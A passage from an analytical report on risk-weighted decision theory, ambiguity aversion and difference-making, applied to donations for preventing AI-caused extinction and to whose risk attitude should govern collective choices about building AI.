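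The paper argues that Dichotomy is probably false even for futures with positive value. A permanent dictator could create almost any kind of society, depending on what he wanted. Different groups might also divide the resources of space, with some using their share well and others wasting it or causing suffering. The total value could then lie almost anywhere between the extremes. Uncertainty about what is valuable spreads the possible values further.

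Splitting Pettigrew's middling future into better and worse versions could therefore change Ruth's verdict. Survival would look better to her than it does in Pettigrew's model if many of the likely futures were moderately good, and worse if many were moderately bad tyrannies. We cannot tell which is the case from his two extreme futures.

When futures vary in this way, avoiding extinction can also conflict with making the future good. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a strong world government that would eliminate a 1% chance of extinction from engineered weapons this century, but would also lock in some authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Maxipok favours the government because that loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

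If extinction has a utility of 0 and the freer future has a utility of 100, Daniel values the future at 99 without the government and 95 with it. Ruth's figures are 98.01 and 95, so both reject the government. Someone with r(p) = pᵏ would accept it only if k were above about 5.1.

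## Aversion to making no difference and to unknown probabilities

So far, the risk function has applied to how the whole world turns out. But people who cautiously prefer bed nets to work to prevent extinction often worry that their own money will achieve nothing, or distrust probabilities that nobody can measure. People often call both attitudes risk aversion, and both can count against work to prevent extinction, even where Ruth's kind of caution favours it.

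### Caution about one's own difference

*Difference-making risk aversion* is aversion to the risk that a person's own action achieves little, rather than the risk that the world goes badly. We model it by replacing the utility of each outcome with the difference the action makes, which is how much better things turn out than if the person had done nothing.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost 100 units of utility. A donor can fund a programme that would certainly prevent it, or one that adds 1 unit whatever happens. These numbers are invented for illustration:

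| | No disaster on the way (99%) | Disaster on the way (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| World if she does nothing | 0 | −100 |
| World with prevention | 0 | 0 |
| World with the sure gain | 1 | −99 |
| Difference prevention makes | 0 | 100 |
| Difference the sure gain makes | 1 | 1 |

Both programmes add 1 unit of expected utility. If the donor applies r(p) = p² to the differences in the last two rows, prevention is worth 0.01² × 100 = 0.01 and the sure gain is worth 1. If she applies it to the state of the world, doing nothing has an REU of −100 + (0.99² × 100) = −1.99. Prevention raises that to 0, a gain of 1.99, while the sure gain still adds 1. Under the same risk function, prevention can therefore be worth a hundredth as much as the sure gain or about twice as much.

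The gap exists because the disaster is unlikely even without the programme. If the disaster were otherwise certain and the programme had a 1% chance of stopping it, prevention would be worth 0.01 on both calculations.

A donor who chooses the sure gain leaves the world exposed to a loss of 99 that she could have ruled out. Judged by the possible outcomes for the world, she chooses as a risk-inclined person would.

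### The conflict with benevolence

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that this attitude fits badly with benevolence. On their account, a purely benevolent person prefers one option to another exactly when it is better, while someone who wants to make a difference can have other preferences. They imagine Jon, who hopes a landslide is severe because he would then save six people instead of two, even though fourteen others would die instead of one.

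Jon's wish is harmless in practice, since he doesn't control the landslide. Their central example shows how caution about differences can lead to worse choices. A fair coin determines how good the world will be:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |

For any positive x, B is better for the world. A gives an even chance of 10 and 20, while B gives an even chance of 10 and 20 + x, so B stochastically dominates A. But compared with doing nothing, A adds 10 however the coin lands, while B adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails. Someone who applies r(p) = p² to these differences values A at 10 and B at (20 + x)/4. She therefore chooses A whenever x is below 20, even when x is 19 and B gives the world an even chance of 10 and 39.

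The problem does not depend on this risk function. As long as small changes in value make only small changes to her preferences, anyone averse to risk in the difference she makes will choose A for some positive x. Someone who maximises the expected difference she makes will not, because doing so always ranks options the same way as expected utility.

Greaves and colleagues also show that people with this attitude can defeat their own shared aims. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project certainly saves two lives but does a small harm, say equivalent to half a life. The risky project saves either four lives or none, and exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed. If each man applies r(p) = p² to the difference he himself makes, he values the safe project at 1.5 and the risky one at 1, so both choose the safe project. Together they do good worth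 three lives, but if both had chosen the risky project, they would certainly have saved four.

This second argument is weaker than the first, because caution about the world can cause similar trouble. In another of their examples, one person is cautious about the state of the world and the other is risk-neutral, like Ruth and Daniel. Each has an option that looks best to them whatever the other does, but the result of both choosing that way is certainly worse than the result of another available pair of options. Greaves and colleagues suggest that such people could solve the problem by agreeing on how cautious to be, whereas Rio and Renzo are already equally cautious and still fail. They could instead be cautious about the difference they make together. But it is hard to say why the group should include only the two of them, and concern for the difference that everyone makes is close to ordinary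 benevolence.

### What can be said for the attitude

One defence of the aversion to making no difference appeals to the desire for a meaningful life. A person who gives up a great deal to prevent an extinction that was never going to happen may feel that her sacrifice was for nothing, when spending on bed nets might have saved hundreds of children. Greaves and colleagues think this desire for meaning often explains the aversion, and they do not claim that the aversion is immoral. But they point out that many people who have it are trying to be benevolent, and it would be odd for such a person's life to gain meaning from pursuing benevolence in a way that conflicts with benevolence.

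Another defence is that actual results matter morally, whoever produces them, so the aversion need not depend on anyone wanting personal credit. We blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who happens to get home safely. Similarly, a society that spent all its spare resources on a threat that never existed would have failed to help people who needed it. But this reasoning also implies that most spending on fire insurance is wasted, since most houses never burn down.

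The best defence is that a donor can estimate what her bed nets will do but has very little idea how good the world will be overall. She might therefore judge options by the difference she makes, as a rule of thumb, and drop the rule when she can see that it recommends a dominated option. This would keep her from choosing the dominated option in the coin example. She could still choose the sure gain over prevention, because the sure gain isn't dominated. Only the sure gain gives the world any chance of reaching a utility of 1.

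Even so, the rule of thumb works badly for extinction. Like Option B in the coin example, work against extinction does its good when the world would otherwise go worse. A donor who considers only the difference they make ignores a cautious person's main reason for doing that work. The defence is more convincing for a choice between two health charities, where neither does much to insure the world against its worst outcomes.

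### Unknown probabilities

The donor above knew that the chance of disaster was 1%. *Ambiguity aversion* is a preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones. In the standard example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single set of probabilities explains this preference, because red and black would both need to have less than a 50% chance in the second urn.

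The *alpha-maximin* rule is one way to represent such people:

1. List all the sets of probabilities that the person takes seriously.
2. Calculate the option's expected utility under each of them.
3. Multiply the highest result by α and the lowest by 1 − α, and add the two.

A person with α below 0.5 is ambiguity-averse. (Some writers, including Greaves and colleagues, attach α to the lowest result instead.) Suppose she thinks the chance of drawing black from the second urn is somewhere between 40% and 60%, and the prize is worth 100 units. With α = 0.25, she values a bet on black at (0.25 × 60) + (0.75 × 40) = 45, and a bet on red also at 45. She values a bet on the first urn at 50.

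Probabilities of AI catastrophe are a clear case of ambiguity. There are no past cases from which to estimate how often AI systems capable of causing human extinction would do so. Experts on the technology disagree enormously, and Hinton calls his figure a wild guess. It is also unclear how much any particular safety project would change the risk. Greaves and colleagues contrast work on advanced AI, where estimates of effectiveness are largely guesswork, with defences against asteroids, where evidence constrains the estimates much more. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, which describes a model for dividing donations between causes, adds that the split of extinction risk between AI, biological and nuclear threats is uncertain. Small changes to this split can move a large part of the recommended donations.

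Ambiguity aversion could make Daniel refuse to build the AI system. Suppose he no longer knows that the chance of extinction is 10%, and thinks only that it lies between 1% and 19%. Building then has an expected utility between 81 and 99. With α = 0.2, he values it at 84.6, just below the 85 he gets from not building. Ruth makes the same choice, but only Daniel would change his mind if research established that the chance was exactly 10%.

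### Combining the two kinds of caution

Buchak applies alpha-maximin to the steady programme, the existential insurance and the existential lottery ticket described earlier, assuming that only the effects of the insurance and the lottery ticket are ambiguous. An ambiguity-averse person then prefers the steady programme to the other two. If the insurance and the lottery ticket are equally ambiguous, that person is indifferent between them, because under alpha-maximin with ordinary expected utility it does not matter whether a gain comes in a good or bad state of the world.

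Risk-avoidant people prefer the insurance, so the theory doesn't determine what someone with both attitudes should choose until we know how strong each attitude is. Suppose the chance of the terrible event is 5%, as in the earlier illustration, and the insurance might cut it by anything from 0 to 2 percentage points. Ruth's gain in REU from the insurance is then between 0 and 3.84, and her gain from the steady programme is 1. She prefers the insurance if her α is above about 0.26, and the steady programme if it is lower. If the insurance would cut the chance by between 0.5 and 1.5 points, she prefers it unless her α is below about 0.02. Better evidence about how much a safety project reduces the risk can therefore matter as much to her choice as her attitude to ambiguity.

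This example assumes the starting risk is known. With AI, the starting risk is ambiguous, which can reverse the effect of ambiguity aversion. Suppose extinction has a utility of 0, survival has a utility of 100, and the chance of extinction is somewhere between 1% and 20%. A safety project would cut that chance by a tenth, whatever it is. The project adds 0.1 units of expected utility if the chance is 1%, and 2 units if it is 20%.

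| Attitude | Ambiguity about the difference made | Ambiguity about the state of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (α = 0.5) | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Averse (α = 0.25) | 0.58 | 1.53 |
| Extremely averse (α = 0) | 0.10 | 2.00 |

Someone averse to ambiguity about the difference she makes gives most weight to the possibility that there was little risk to reduce. If she is instead averse to ambiguity about how the world goes, she gives most weight to the possibility that the risk is high, which is when the project helps most. The example shows that work against extinction can reduce ambiguity about the world's overall value, which is already very ambiguous. Greaves and colleagues claim only that there is no particular reason to think such work increases that ambiguity.

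They also find that groups can do worse when their members are averse to ambiguity about the difference they each make. Suppose two people each bet on one of the urns, one on black and the other on red. A winning bet on the known urn saves ten lives, and a winning bet on the unknown urn does slightly more good. If both choose the unknown urn, exactly one of them wins, so the better result is certain. But if they are averse enough to ambiguity about what they each achieve, both will choose the known urn. Unlike difference-making risk aversion, this attitude doesn't have to violate stochastic dominance.

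### The long-run effects of ordinary giving

The argument that ambiguity aversion favours bed nets also depends on our knowing what bed nets do. We can estimate from trials roughly how many children they save, but not how those children and their descendants will affect population, politics or technology over the following centuries. Greaves and colleagues note the objection that ordinary giving involves at least as much ambiguity about the further future as work to prevent extinction does, and plausibly more.

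This is a strong reply to a donor who cares about all the effects of her giving, because she can't count the unknown effects of AI safety work against it and leave out those of bed nets. But she might have a principled reason to set aside distant effects altogether, if any guess about whether they are good or bad would be arbitrary. The model that Rethink Priorities describes lets users do this with a "cluelessness" factor for each future period. Setting the factor to zero for effects more than 500 years away applies the same rule to every cause, but it removes nearly all the value that the model gives to preventing extinction and hardly changes the score for bed nets, which comes mostly from the first few years.

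### How the attitudes reorder causes

Laura Duffy's 2023 study for Rethink Priorities, mentioned earlier for its REU results, also modelled aversion to making no difference and to unknown probabilities. Duffy simulated spending $1,000 on each of several projects and measured the results in years of healthy human life or their equivalent. The projects included two on existential risk, the riskier of which does more good on average but is more likely to fail or backfire. Each of these two came in two versions, with effects lasting either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years.

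Duffy modeled caution about the world by applying REU to eight possible states, which differed in whether hens were suffering greatly, whether shrimp were, and whether an existential catastrophe destroyed the value of the future. Other models applied caution to the difference a donation makes. One was a difference-making version of REU that Duffy developed with Hayley Clatterbuck, and another gave harms extra weight in proportion to their size.

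The table below gives the corrected results for four of the projects as powers of ten. A score of 3 means 1,000 units of benefit for each $1,000, and a score of −3 means 1,000 units of harm. The units can differ between columns, so comparisons within a column matter most.

| Project | Expected value | REU | REU with strong ambiguity aversion | Difference-making REU | Expected difference with strong ambiguity aversion |
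|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier existential-risk project, long effects | 5.0 | 4.3 | −4.2 | −5.3 | −5.1 |
| Safer existential-risk project, long effects | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 | −3.8 | 4.4 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Malaria nets | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

REU alone does not change the ranking of the four projects, although on these finer scores both existential-risk projects fall by a factor of about five relative to malaria nets. Difference-making REU ranks both existential-risk projects below doing nothing. Even mild risk aversion produces this result. An expected utility maximiser would give up saving 10 people for certain for anything above a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Rethink Priorities found that someone who needed at least a 3% chance would, on the difference-making model, fund none of the existential-risk projects. If her risk function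 raises p to a fixed power, that power is only about 1.3, whereas Ruth's is 2, which means she would need a 10% chance.

The negative scores arise because the projects might increase the risk of catastrophe, and a cautious person gives that possibility extra weight. A low chance of success cannot by itself make a project worse than doing nothing. That extra weight is also why the safer project does so much better than the riskier one under strong ambiguity aversion.

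The last two columns differ in what counts as making a difference. Under difference-making REU, a project makes a difference only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. In the last column, lowering the probability of a catastrophe counts. This change moves the safer project from well below doing nothing to first place. A donor who worries about achieving nothing therefore has to decide whether lowering the probability of extinction is itself an achievement.

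The study used guesses for many of its inputs and did not account for diminishing returns or repeated donations. Its numbers are more useful for showing how a ranking of charities depends on attitudes toward uncertainty than for choosing a charity.

### Later work by Rethink Priorities

After the study, Rethink Priorities planned to use REU and other decision theories alongside expected value. In May 2026 it launched a fund that divides donations between causes using 14 combinations of moral and empirical views, with eight possible attitudes to risk. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the fund's first round distributed more than $700,000.

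Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* illustrates how much the attitude matters with a donor who has $10 million and cares only about humans, including those in the far future. If she is risk-neutral, the model allocates all her money to a biosecurity fund. If she is sceptical of the most optimistic results, it allocates everything to GiveWell, which funds global health programmes. The sceptical setting gives full weight to results up to the 97.5th percentile, rapidly decreasing weight to those between the 97.5th and 99.9th, and no weight to those above the 99.9th.

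| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Score when sceptical of the best results |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.1 × 10³¹ | −5.2 × 10²⁹ |
| AI | 1.1 × 10³⁰ | −2.7 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The AI fund's sceptical score is negative and about 25 times the size of its risk-neutral score, so its positive average must be a small difference between very large possible benefits and almost equally large possible harms. The sceptical setting discounts the best results but keeps the worst ones, which greatly lowers the score of any fund like this. The setting also applies to the difference each fund makes, not to the state of the world, so it is closer to difference-making risk aversion than to Ruth's attitude.

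A donor may also be unsure which attitude to take. In the same example, suppose she has 80% confidence in the sceptical setting and 20% in the risk-neutral one. If she divides her money in those proportions, GiveWell gets $8 million and the biosecurity fund gets $2 million. If she averages the scores instead, the biosecurity fund gets everything, because its risk-neutral score is so large. The AI fund's average score would be negative unless she had at least 96% confidence in the risk-neutral setting.

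## Whose attitude to risk should govern a choice made for everyone

If Daniel ran the company that could build the AI system, Ruth and everyone else would face the same 10% chance of extinction as he would. A few companies and governments are in roughly his position. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10–25%, while their companies have kept developing AI.

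If Buchak is right that several attitudes to risk are rational, someone has to decide whose attitude should govern a choice made for everyone. The question does not arise on the orthodox view, which allows only one rational attitude to risk.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that this discussion is largely missing from AI governance. It draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that deciding how safe is safe enough requires interpreting the public's values as well as calculating the danger. The paper defines *risk tolerance* as the amount of risk that a society or person will bear. In this report's terms, risk tolerance depends on both utilities and the risk function.

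### The Risk Principle

Buchak, in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), starts with choices made for one other person. Suppose an acquaintance hurts his shoulder, and it is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. You can apply heat or ice. The utilities in this table are invented for illustration:

| Treatment | If it is a spasm | If it is a pulled muscle | Value with r(p) = p | Value with r(p) = p² |
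|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Relief (10) | Intense pain (0) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Ice | Moderate pain (3) | Mild pain (6) | 4.5 | 3.75 |

Buchak thinks you could reasonably choose either treatment for yourself. But if you don't know your acquaintance's attitude to risk, she thinks you should give him ice. If you applied heat, he could criticise you even if the injury turned out to be a spasm.

Her *Risk Principle* generalises this. Under this principle, someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise choose as if the person had the most risk-avoidant attitude that is reasonable.

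"Reasonable" is narrower than "rational" here, so the principle does not require maximin. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024) reports Buchak's suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible consequences as about the better half is not unreasonable, but is close to the limit. Ruth cares three times as much. A risk function that raises p to a power of about 2.6 gives Buchak's ratio. Someone with that function would value building the AI system at about 76, compared to Ruth's 81, and, like Ruth, would refuse to build it. In the shoulder example, she would switch to heat once the chance of a pulled muscle fell below about 35%.

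Buchak thinks we should treat tastes differently from attitudes to risk, because caution is the default attitude to risk and there is no default taste. If you are buying ice cream for someone and don't know whether he likes chocolate or vanilla, you can reasonably go by what most people prefer. But if most people would take a risk and a sizeable minority would not, she thinks the majority's view isn't a strong enough reason to take the risk for him.

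She explains this difference by what you would have to say to him afterwards. If you used heat on a pulled muscle and left him in intense pain, "it might have been a spasm" would be a poor answer. "Heat might have been much worse" would be a better answer if you used ice on a spasm and left him in moderate pain. People who end up with worse outcomes are owed a stronger justification, unless they wanted to take the risk.

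Buchak's *Weighing the risks of climate change* (2019) extends the principle to future people. She argues that, since we don't know their attitudes to risk, climate policy should give more weight to worse consequences while still counting the better ones. She presents this as an alternative to the Precautionary Principle that takes account of what precautions cost.

Buchak also uses the Risk Principle to argue that a society should give priority to worse-off people when it distributes benefits. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) rejects this argument, partly because it assumes that people should reason as if they were equally likely to be anyone. The shoulder example doesn't depend on that assumption. In a July 2026 talk, Buchak (2026) still argued that distributing benefits is closely connected to taking risks for others, and described several possible principles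 for taking such risks.

### Extra weight without a veto

Pettigrew agrees that cautious people deserve special consideration. He imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. If the leader falls there, she will pull down the whole group and badly injure them all. The weather is changing, so she has to decide without consulting the others. All eight agree on the probabilities and on how good or bad each outcome would be, but five would accept the risk of going on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back.

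But he thinks the Risk Principle goes too far, for three reasons:

- **Unlikely attitudes:** Suppose there is only a one-in-a-million chance that your acquaintance would reject a risk. The principle still tells you not to take it for him. Pettigrew thinks that even if he turned out to be that one person in a million, he could not fault you for relying on such strong evidence.
- **Groups:** A reasonable person could be cautious enough to oppose nuclear power. If one such person could veto it, no government could permissibly build a nuclear power station. Pettigrew thinks governments may build them, provided they give cautious citizens extra weight.
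- **Choices without harm:** You are choosing a holiday for yourself and a cautious friend. Budapest will certainly be very good, while Bucharest will be either good or wonderful. Pettigrew sees nothing wrong with choosing Bucharest, since the worst that can happen is a good holiday.

His amended principle applies only when a choice might cause harm. When choosing for one person, you combine the attitudes to risk she might have, weighting each by its probability but giving extra weight to the more cautious ones. For a group, you combine the members' attitudes and again favour the cautious ones. If you don't know who the members will be, you do this for each possible group and combine the results in the same way.

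Pettigrew does not say how much extra weight caution should get, but he suggests that a group's risk function could be a weighted average of its members' functions. If Ruth and Daniel get equal weight in their original choice, building is worth (81 + 90)/2 = 85.5, slightly more than the 85 for not building. If Ruth's attitude gets more than about 56% of the weight, not building is worth more. In a large population of people like Ruth and people like Daniel, where each person like Ruth gets twice the weight of each person like Daniel, not building is worth more if people like Ruth make up more than about 38% of the population. The choice can therefore depend on how much extra weight caution gets, and the climbers example shows only that it should get some.

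### Overriding a unanimous preference

A group's risk function still has to apply to something. Pettigrew applies it to the total welfare in each outcome, and this can lead to a choice that nobody in the group wants. In his example, Ann maximises expected utility and Bob is slightly risk-avoidant, with r(p) = p^1.4. Someone must choose between two options for them, and a fair coin determines the results:

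| Option | Heads | Tails | Value to Ann | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ann 12, Bob 0 (total 12) | Ann −8, Bob 0 (total −8) | 2 | 0 |
| B | Ann 1, Bob 12 (total 13) | Ann 1, Bob −8 (total −7) | 1 | −0.42 |

Suppose that under option A, Ann faces a gamble on a coin toss and Bob gets nothing, while under option B, Ann gets 1 unit of welfare and Bob faces the same gamble. Ann prefers A because the gamble is worth 2 units to her. Bob also prefers A because he would rather have nothing than face the gamble. But total welfare is one unit higher under B however the coin lands, so ranking the options by total welfare alone favors B.

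Pettigrew replies that this is not an objection to REU in particular. B is the right choice under any plausible decision theory that measures outcomes by total welfare, including the expected utility theory that longtermists favour, because B is certain to produce more welfare. He attributes the conflict to Ann and Bob's different attitudes to risk.

His first point is correct, but the conflict can arise even when everyone has the same attitude. In the 2022 working-paper version of his article, Mogensen considers two people who both have r(p) = p². They can each have 5 units of welfare for certain, or a coin flip can determine which of them gets 11 and which gets nothing. Each values the coin flip at 2.75, so both prefer the certain 5. But the coin flip always gives a total of 11, while the certain option gives 10.

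Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes to risk cannot justify overriding a unanimous preference, though he does not assume that overriding one is wrong. If we shouldn't expose people to risks that they would refuse for themselves, we should use each person's own risk function to work out how much each option is worth to her, and then combine those values. In the coin-flip case, this means choosing the certain 5.

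In a 2023 reply, *Utilitarianism and risk*, Pettigrew says that we have to justify to people the risk function we use, rather than the choice itself. He compares this to probabilities. If two people have the same evidence but rationally disagree about whether the stock market will rise, utilitarianism doesn't tell us whose probability to use when we choose for them. We need a way to settle this that we can defend to both. We can then tell people who object to the result that they were thinking about their own welfare rather than everyone's.

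Mogensen answers this using a similar case based on the Allais choices. When the options differ only in who gets what, the total is certain, so every risk function gives the same verdict. We could truthfully tell the two people that we used their own attitude to risk, but this would not show that their attitude influenced the choice. His answer seems right, and it makes Pettigrew's principle hard to defend as a form of respect. Pettigrew could still defend it as a way of filling a gap in utilitarianism, but he would then need another reason to give cautious people extra weight.

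### Whether other people's attitudes count

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh question whether we need to consider other people's attitudes to risk at all. On Buchak's view, Ruth's risk function is her own judgement about how to pursue her goals. If that function doesn't determine what is in her interest, someone who wants to promote her interests has little reason to use it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh make a possible exception for elected representatives and legal proxies, who act on other people's behalf. This might give a government a reason, which an AI company lacks, to use its citizens' attitudes to risk.

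If people's risk functions do determine what is in their interest, another problem arises. Two policies can have the same chances of producing the same pattern of benefits but assign the benefits to different people. An impartial policymaker would be indifferent between them, even though one may be better for everyone by their own standards.

Ignoring Ruth's attitude to risk resembles paternalism, which is a reason to consider it even if it doesn't determine her interests. Mogensen points out that if you act for someone's sake but replace her judgement with your own, you fail to treat her as having authority over her own life. This is even harder to justify if you admit that her attitude is as reasonable as yours. But the argument applies only to someone acting for Ruth's sake, and a company might build AI for other reasons.

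Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that we should favour cautious people's attitudes to risk. They note that Buchak herself concedes that doing so can look unprincipled. We could instead use the average of all reasonable attitudes, or rank one option above another only if every reasonable attitude does. In Ruth and Daniel's case, the second rule would not rank either building or not building above the other.

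They think a more natural explanation of the climbers example is that the leader should not impose a serious risk of harm on people who haven't consented to it. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky operation that is beneficial on average if the patient agrees, even without knowing the patient's general attitude to risk. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid the operation because the patient might be very cautious.

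Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't claim that we have a duty to avoid imposing such risks. If we do, the duty could restrict AI developers more than the Risk Principle does. People like Daniel could also object to a company that exposed them to a 10% chance of extinction without asking, even though they would have said yes.

### When the choice changes who exists

Future people raise a further problem. Mogensen's preferred way of respecting people's attitudes to risk is to calculate an option's REU for each person and then combine the results. But if humanity might go extinct, many possible people will exist in some outcomes and not in others. Mogensen argues that someone who doesn't exist has no level of welfare, not even zero, so we cannot calculate an option's REU for a person who might never exist, and therefore cannot combine everyone's REU.

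Some philosophers assign a welfare of zero to people who never exist, which would avoid the problem. Mogensen finds that view incredible and compares it to the idea that logic has a temperature.

Another possible solution is to divide the outcomes according to who exists in them. For each possible population, we would add up what the option is worth to each member, supposing that this population exists. We would then apply the risk function to those totals. Mogensen tests this rule on an example that he credits to Timothy Luke Williamson, with three equally likely states and r(p) = p² for everyone:

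| Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 under option G | State 3 under option H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | Does not exist | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | Does not exist | 1 |

The first two states are the same under both options. The only difference is that in state 3, H adds Csaba, whose life is worth living. It would be strange to think that this makes H worse, but the rule implies that it does:

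1. Under G, each state has a different population. The totals are 4, 10 and 10, so G is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6 = 6.67.
2. Under H, all three people exist in both state 2 and state 3, so the rule treats those states as one event.
3. Supposing that event happens, Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 and 0, which is worth 2.5 to each of them. Csaba has an even chance of 1 and 0, which is worth 0.25. The total is 5.25.
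4. H is therefore worth 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25 = 4.56.

The rule goes wrong because it replaces several outcomes with a single value, which REU theory does not allow. If we instead apply the risk function directly to total welfare, H comes out better, as it should. But that method overrides unanimous preferences. Mogensen concludes that no known way of combining people's attitudes both respects them when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it varies. He has not proved that no such method could exist.

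Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise a different problem, based on the philosopher Derek Parfit's observation that many policies affect who will be born. Such policies can also affect those people's attitudes to risk. Suppose you could have a child in your twenties, who would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up to be cautious. Or you could wait until your thirties and have a different child, who would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk.

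Whether you take the gamble and have the first child or wait and have the second, the attitude to risk of the child you have implies that you should have made the other choice.

One solution is to judge each option by the attitudes to risk people would have if you took it, but this can favor an option that is worse whether things go well or badly. Suppose you will have a child with an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life wherever you live. In the suburbs the child would grow up cautious, and in the city a different child would grow up to love risk. For illustration, let the possible utilities be 105 and 5 in the suburbs and 100 and 0 in the city. A cautious child with r(p) = p² would value the suburban gamble at 30, while a risk-loving child with r(p) = √p would value the city gamble at about 71. This solution therefore favors moving to the city, although utility there would be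 5 lower in either case.

Advanced AI could change how people live and who is born far more than moving house does. Pettigrew tries to limit the problem by saying that if you would reject a risk on behalf of each possible population, you should also reject it when you don't know which population will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that this condition is unlikely to hold, and that similar puzzles arise if every population is cautious but to different degrees.

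Using one fixed attitude for all future people would avoid these puzzles, because the attitude would not change from one option to another. Buchak's default does this as long as we don't know what future people will be like. But the default needs another justification if respect for individuals cannot justify it, for the reasons Mogensen gives.

### What people alive now would accept

These objections do not apply to people who are already alive. Those people exist whatever we decide about AI, so each option has a definite value for them, and we can ask them about their attitudes to risk. Mogensen accepts that respect for those attitudes could be one part of morality, though he thinks that part is largely irrelevant to the long-run future. It is still relevant to a catastrophe that could kill everyone now alive.

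The conflict between individual and total welfare is also less serious for extinction, because people would live or die together. Suppose Ruth and Daniel were the only two people, and the utilities in their original choice measured each person's welfare. Building would be worth 81 to Ruth and 90 to Daniel, a total of 171, compared to 170 for not building. Applying the average of their risk functions to their total welfare also gives 171. The two methods can again give different results if the benefits of AI go mainly to some people and the harms mainly to others.

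Either method requires knowing how common attitudes like Ruth's are. Pettigrew says the evidence suggests that most people are risk-averse. But only a minority made the Allais choices in the study by Oliver that Pettigrew cites, and diminishing marginal utility could explain much of people's caution about money.

Recent polling on AI shows more about how likely voters think extinction is than about their attitudes to risk. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026. In that poll, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Neither figure shows how large a chance of extinction voters would accept. The second reflects political priorities, and a voter could think extinction likely, find the risk completely unacceptable and still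 rank the cost of living and health care higher.

AI developers may not be asking the public what level of risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 0% for consultation on this question, finding no evidence that the developer had sought the views of the public or regulators.

A survey could usefully ask people for the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for the benefits of AI, but their answers alone would not reveal their attitude to risk. Suppose extinction has a utility of 0, the world with AI has a utility of 100, and someone answers 5%. She might maximise expected utility and value the world without AI at 95, or she might have the risk function r(p) = p² and value that world at 90.25. To tell these possibilities apart, the survey would also need questions like the Allais choices, which keep the outcomes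 the same and vary their probabilities.

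## How much extinction risk to accept for the benefits of AI

If we know a person's utilities and risk function, we can calculate the highest chance of extinction she should accept for the benefits of AI.

### A formula for the largest acceptable risk

Suppose extinction has a utility of 0. Stopping AI development is certain to lead to a world with utility u₀. Developing AI causes extinction with probability x and otherwise leads to a better world with utility u₁.

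An expected utility maximiser values development at (1 − x)u₁. She should go ahead if this is more than u₀, or equivalently if x is below 1 − u₀/u₁.

For someone who maximises REU with r(p) = pᵏ, the limit takes three steps:

1. She values development at (1 − x)ᵏu₁, so she goes ahead if (1 − x)ᵏu₁ is more than u₀.
2. Dividing by u₁ and taking the k-th root, 1 − x must be more than (u₀/u₁)^(1/k).
3. So x must be below 1 − (u₀/u₁)^(1/k).

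| u₀/u₁ | Limit with k = 1 | Limit with k = 2 | Limit with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| 2/3 | 33% | 18% | 13% |
| 0.85 | 15% | 7.8% | 5.3% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 2.5% | 1.7% |

The third row is Ruth and Daniel's original choice. Daniel (k = 1) accepts any risk below 15% and Ruth (k = 2) any risk below 7.8%, so they disagree only about risks between those figures.

A risk function of this form never lowers the limit by more than a factor of k. The ratio of the utilities can put the limit anywhere between 0 and 100%. So we need to know how much better the world with AI would be before we ask how cautious to be.

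### Economic growth and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses standard models of the value of consumption and life to estimate how much better off people would be with the benefits of AI. The paper appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024.

In his first model, each year of using an advanced AI raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. He says he made up the risk figure. Society chooses how many years to use the AI, and people who survive enjoy the higher consumption forever.

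How much extinction risk to accept depends on how much a year of life is worth compared to a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. The first year of AI use is therefore worthwhile, because it brings a gain worth 10% of consumption, while the 1% extinction risk brings a loss worth 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, and extra consumption matters less to them. Society should stop using AI when the ratio reaches 10, because the loss then equals the gain.

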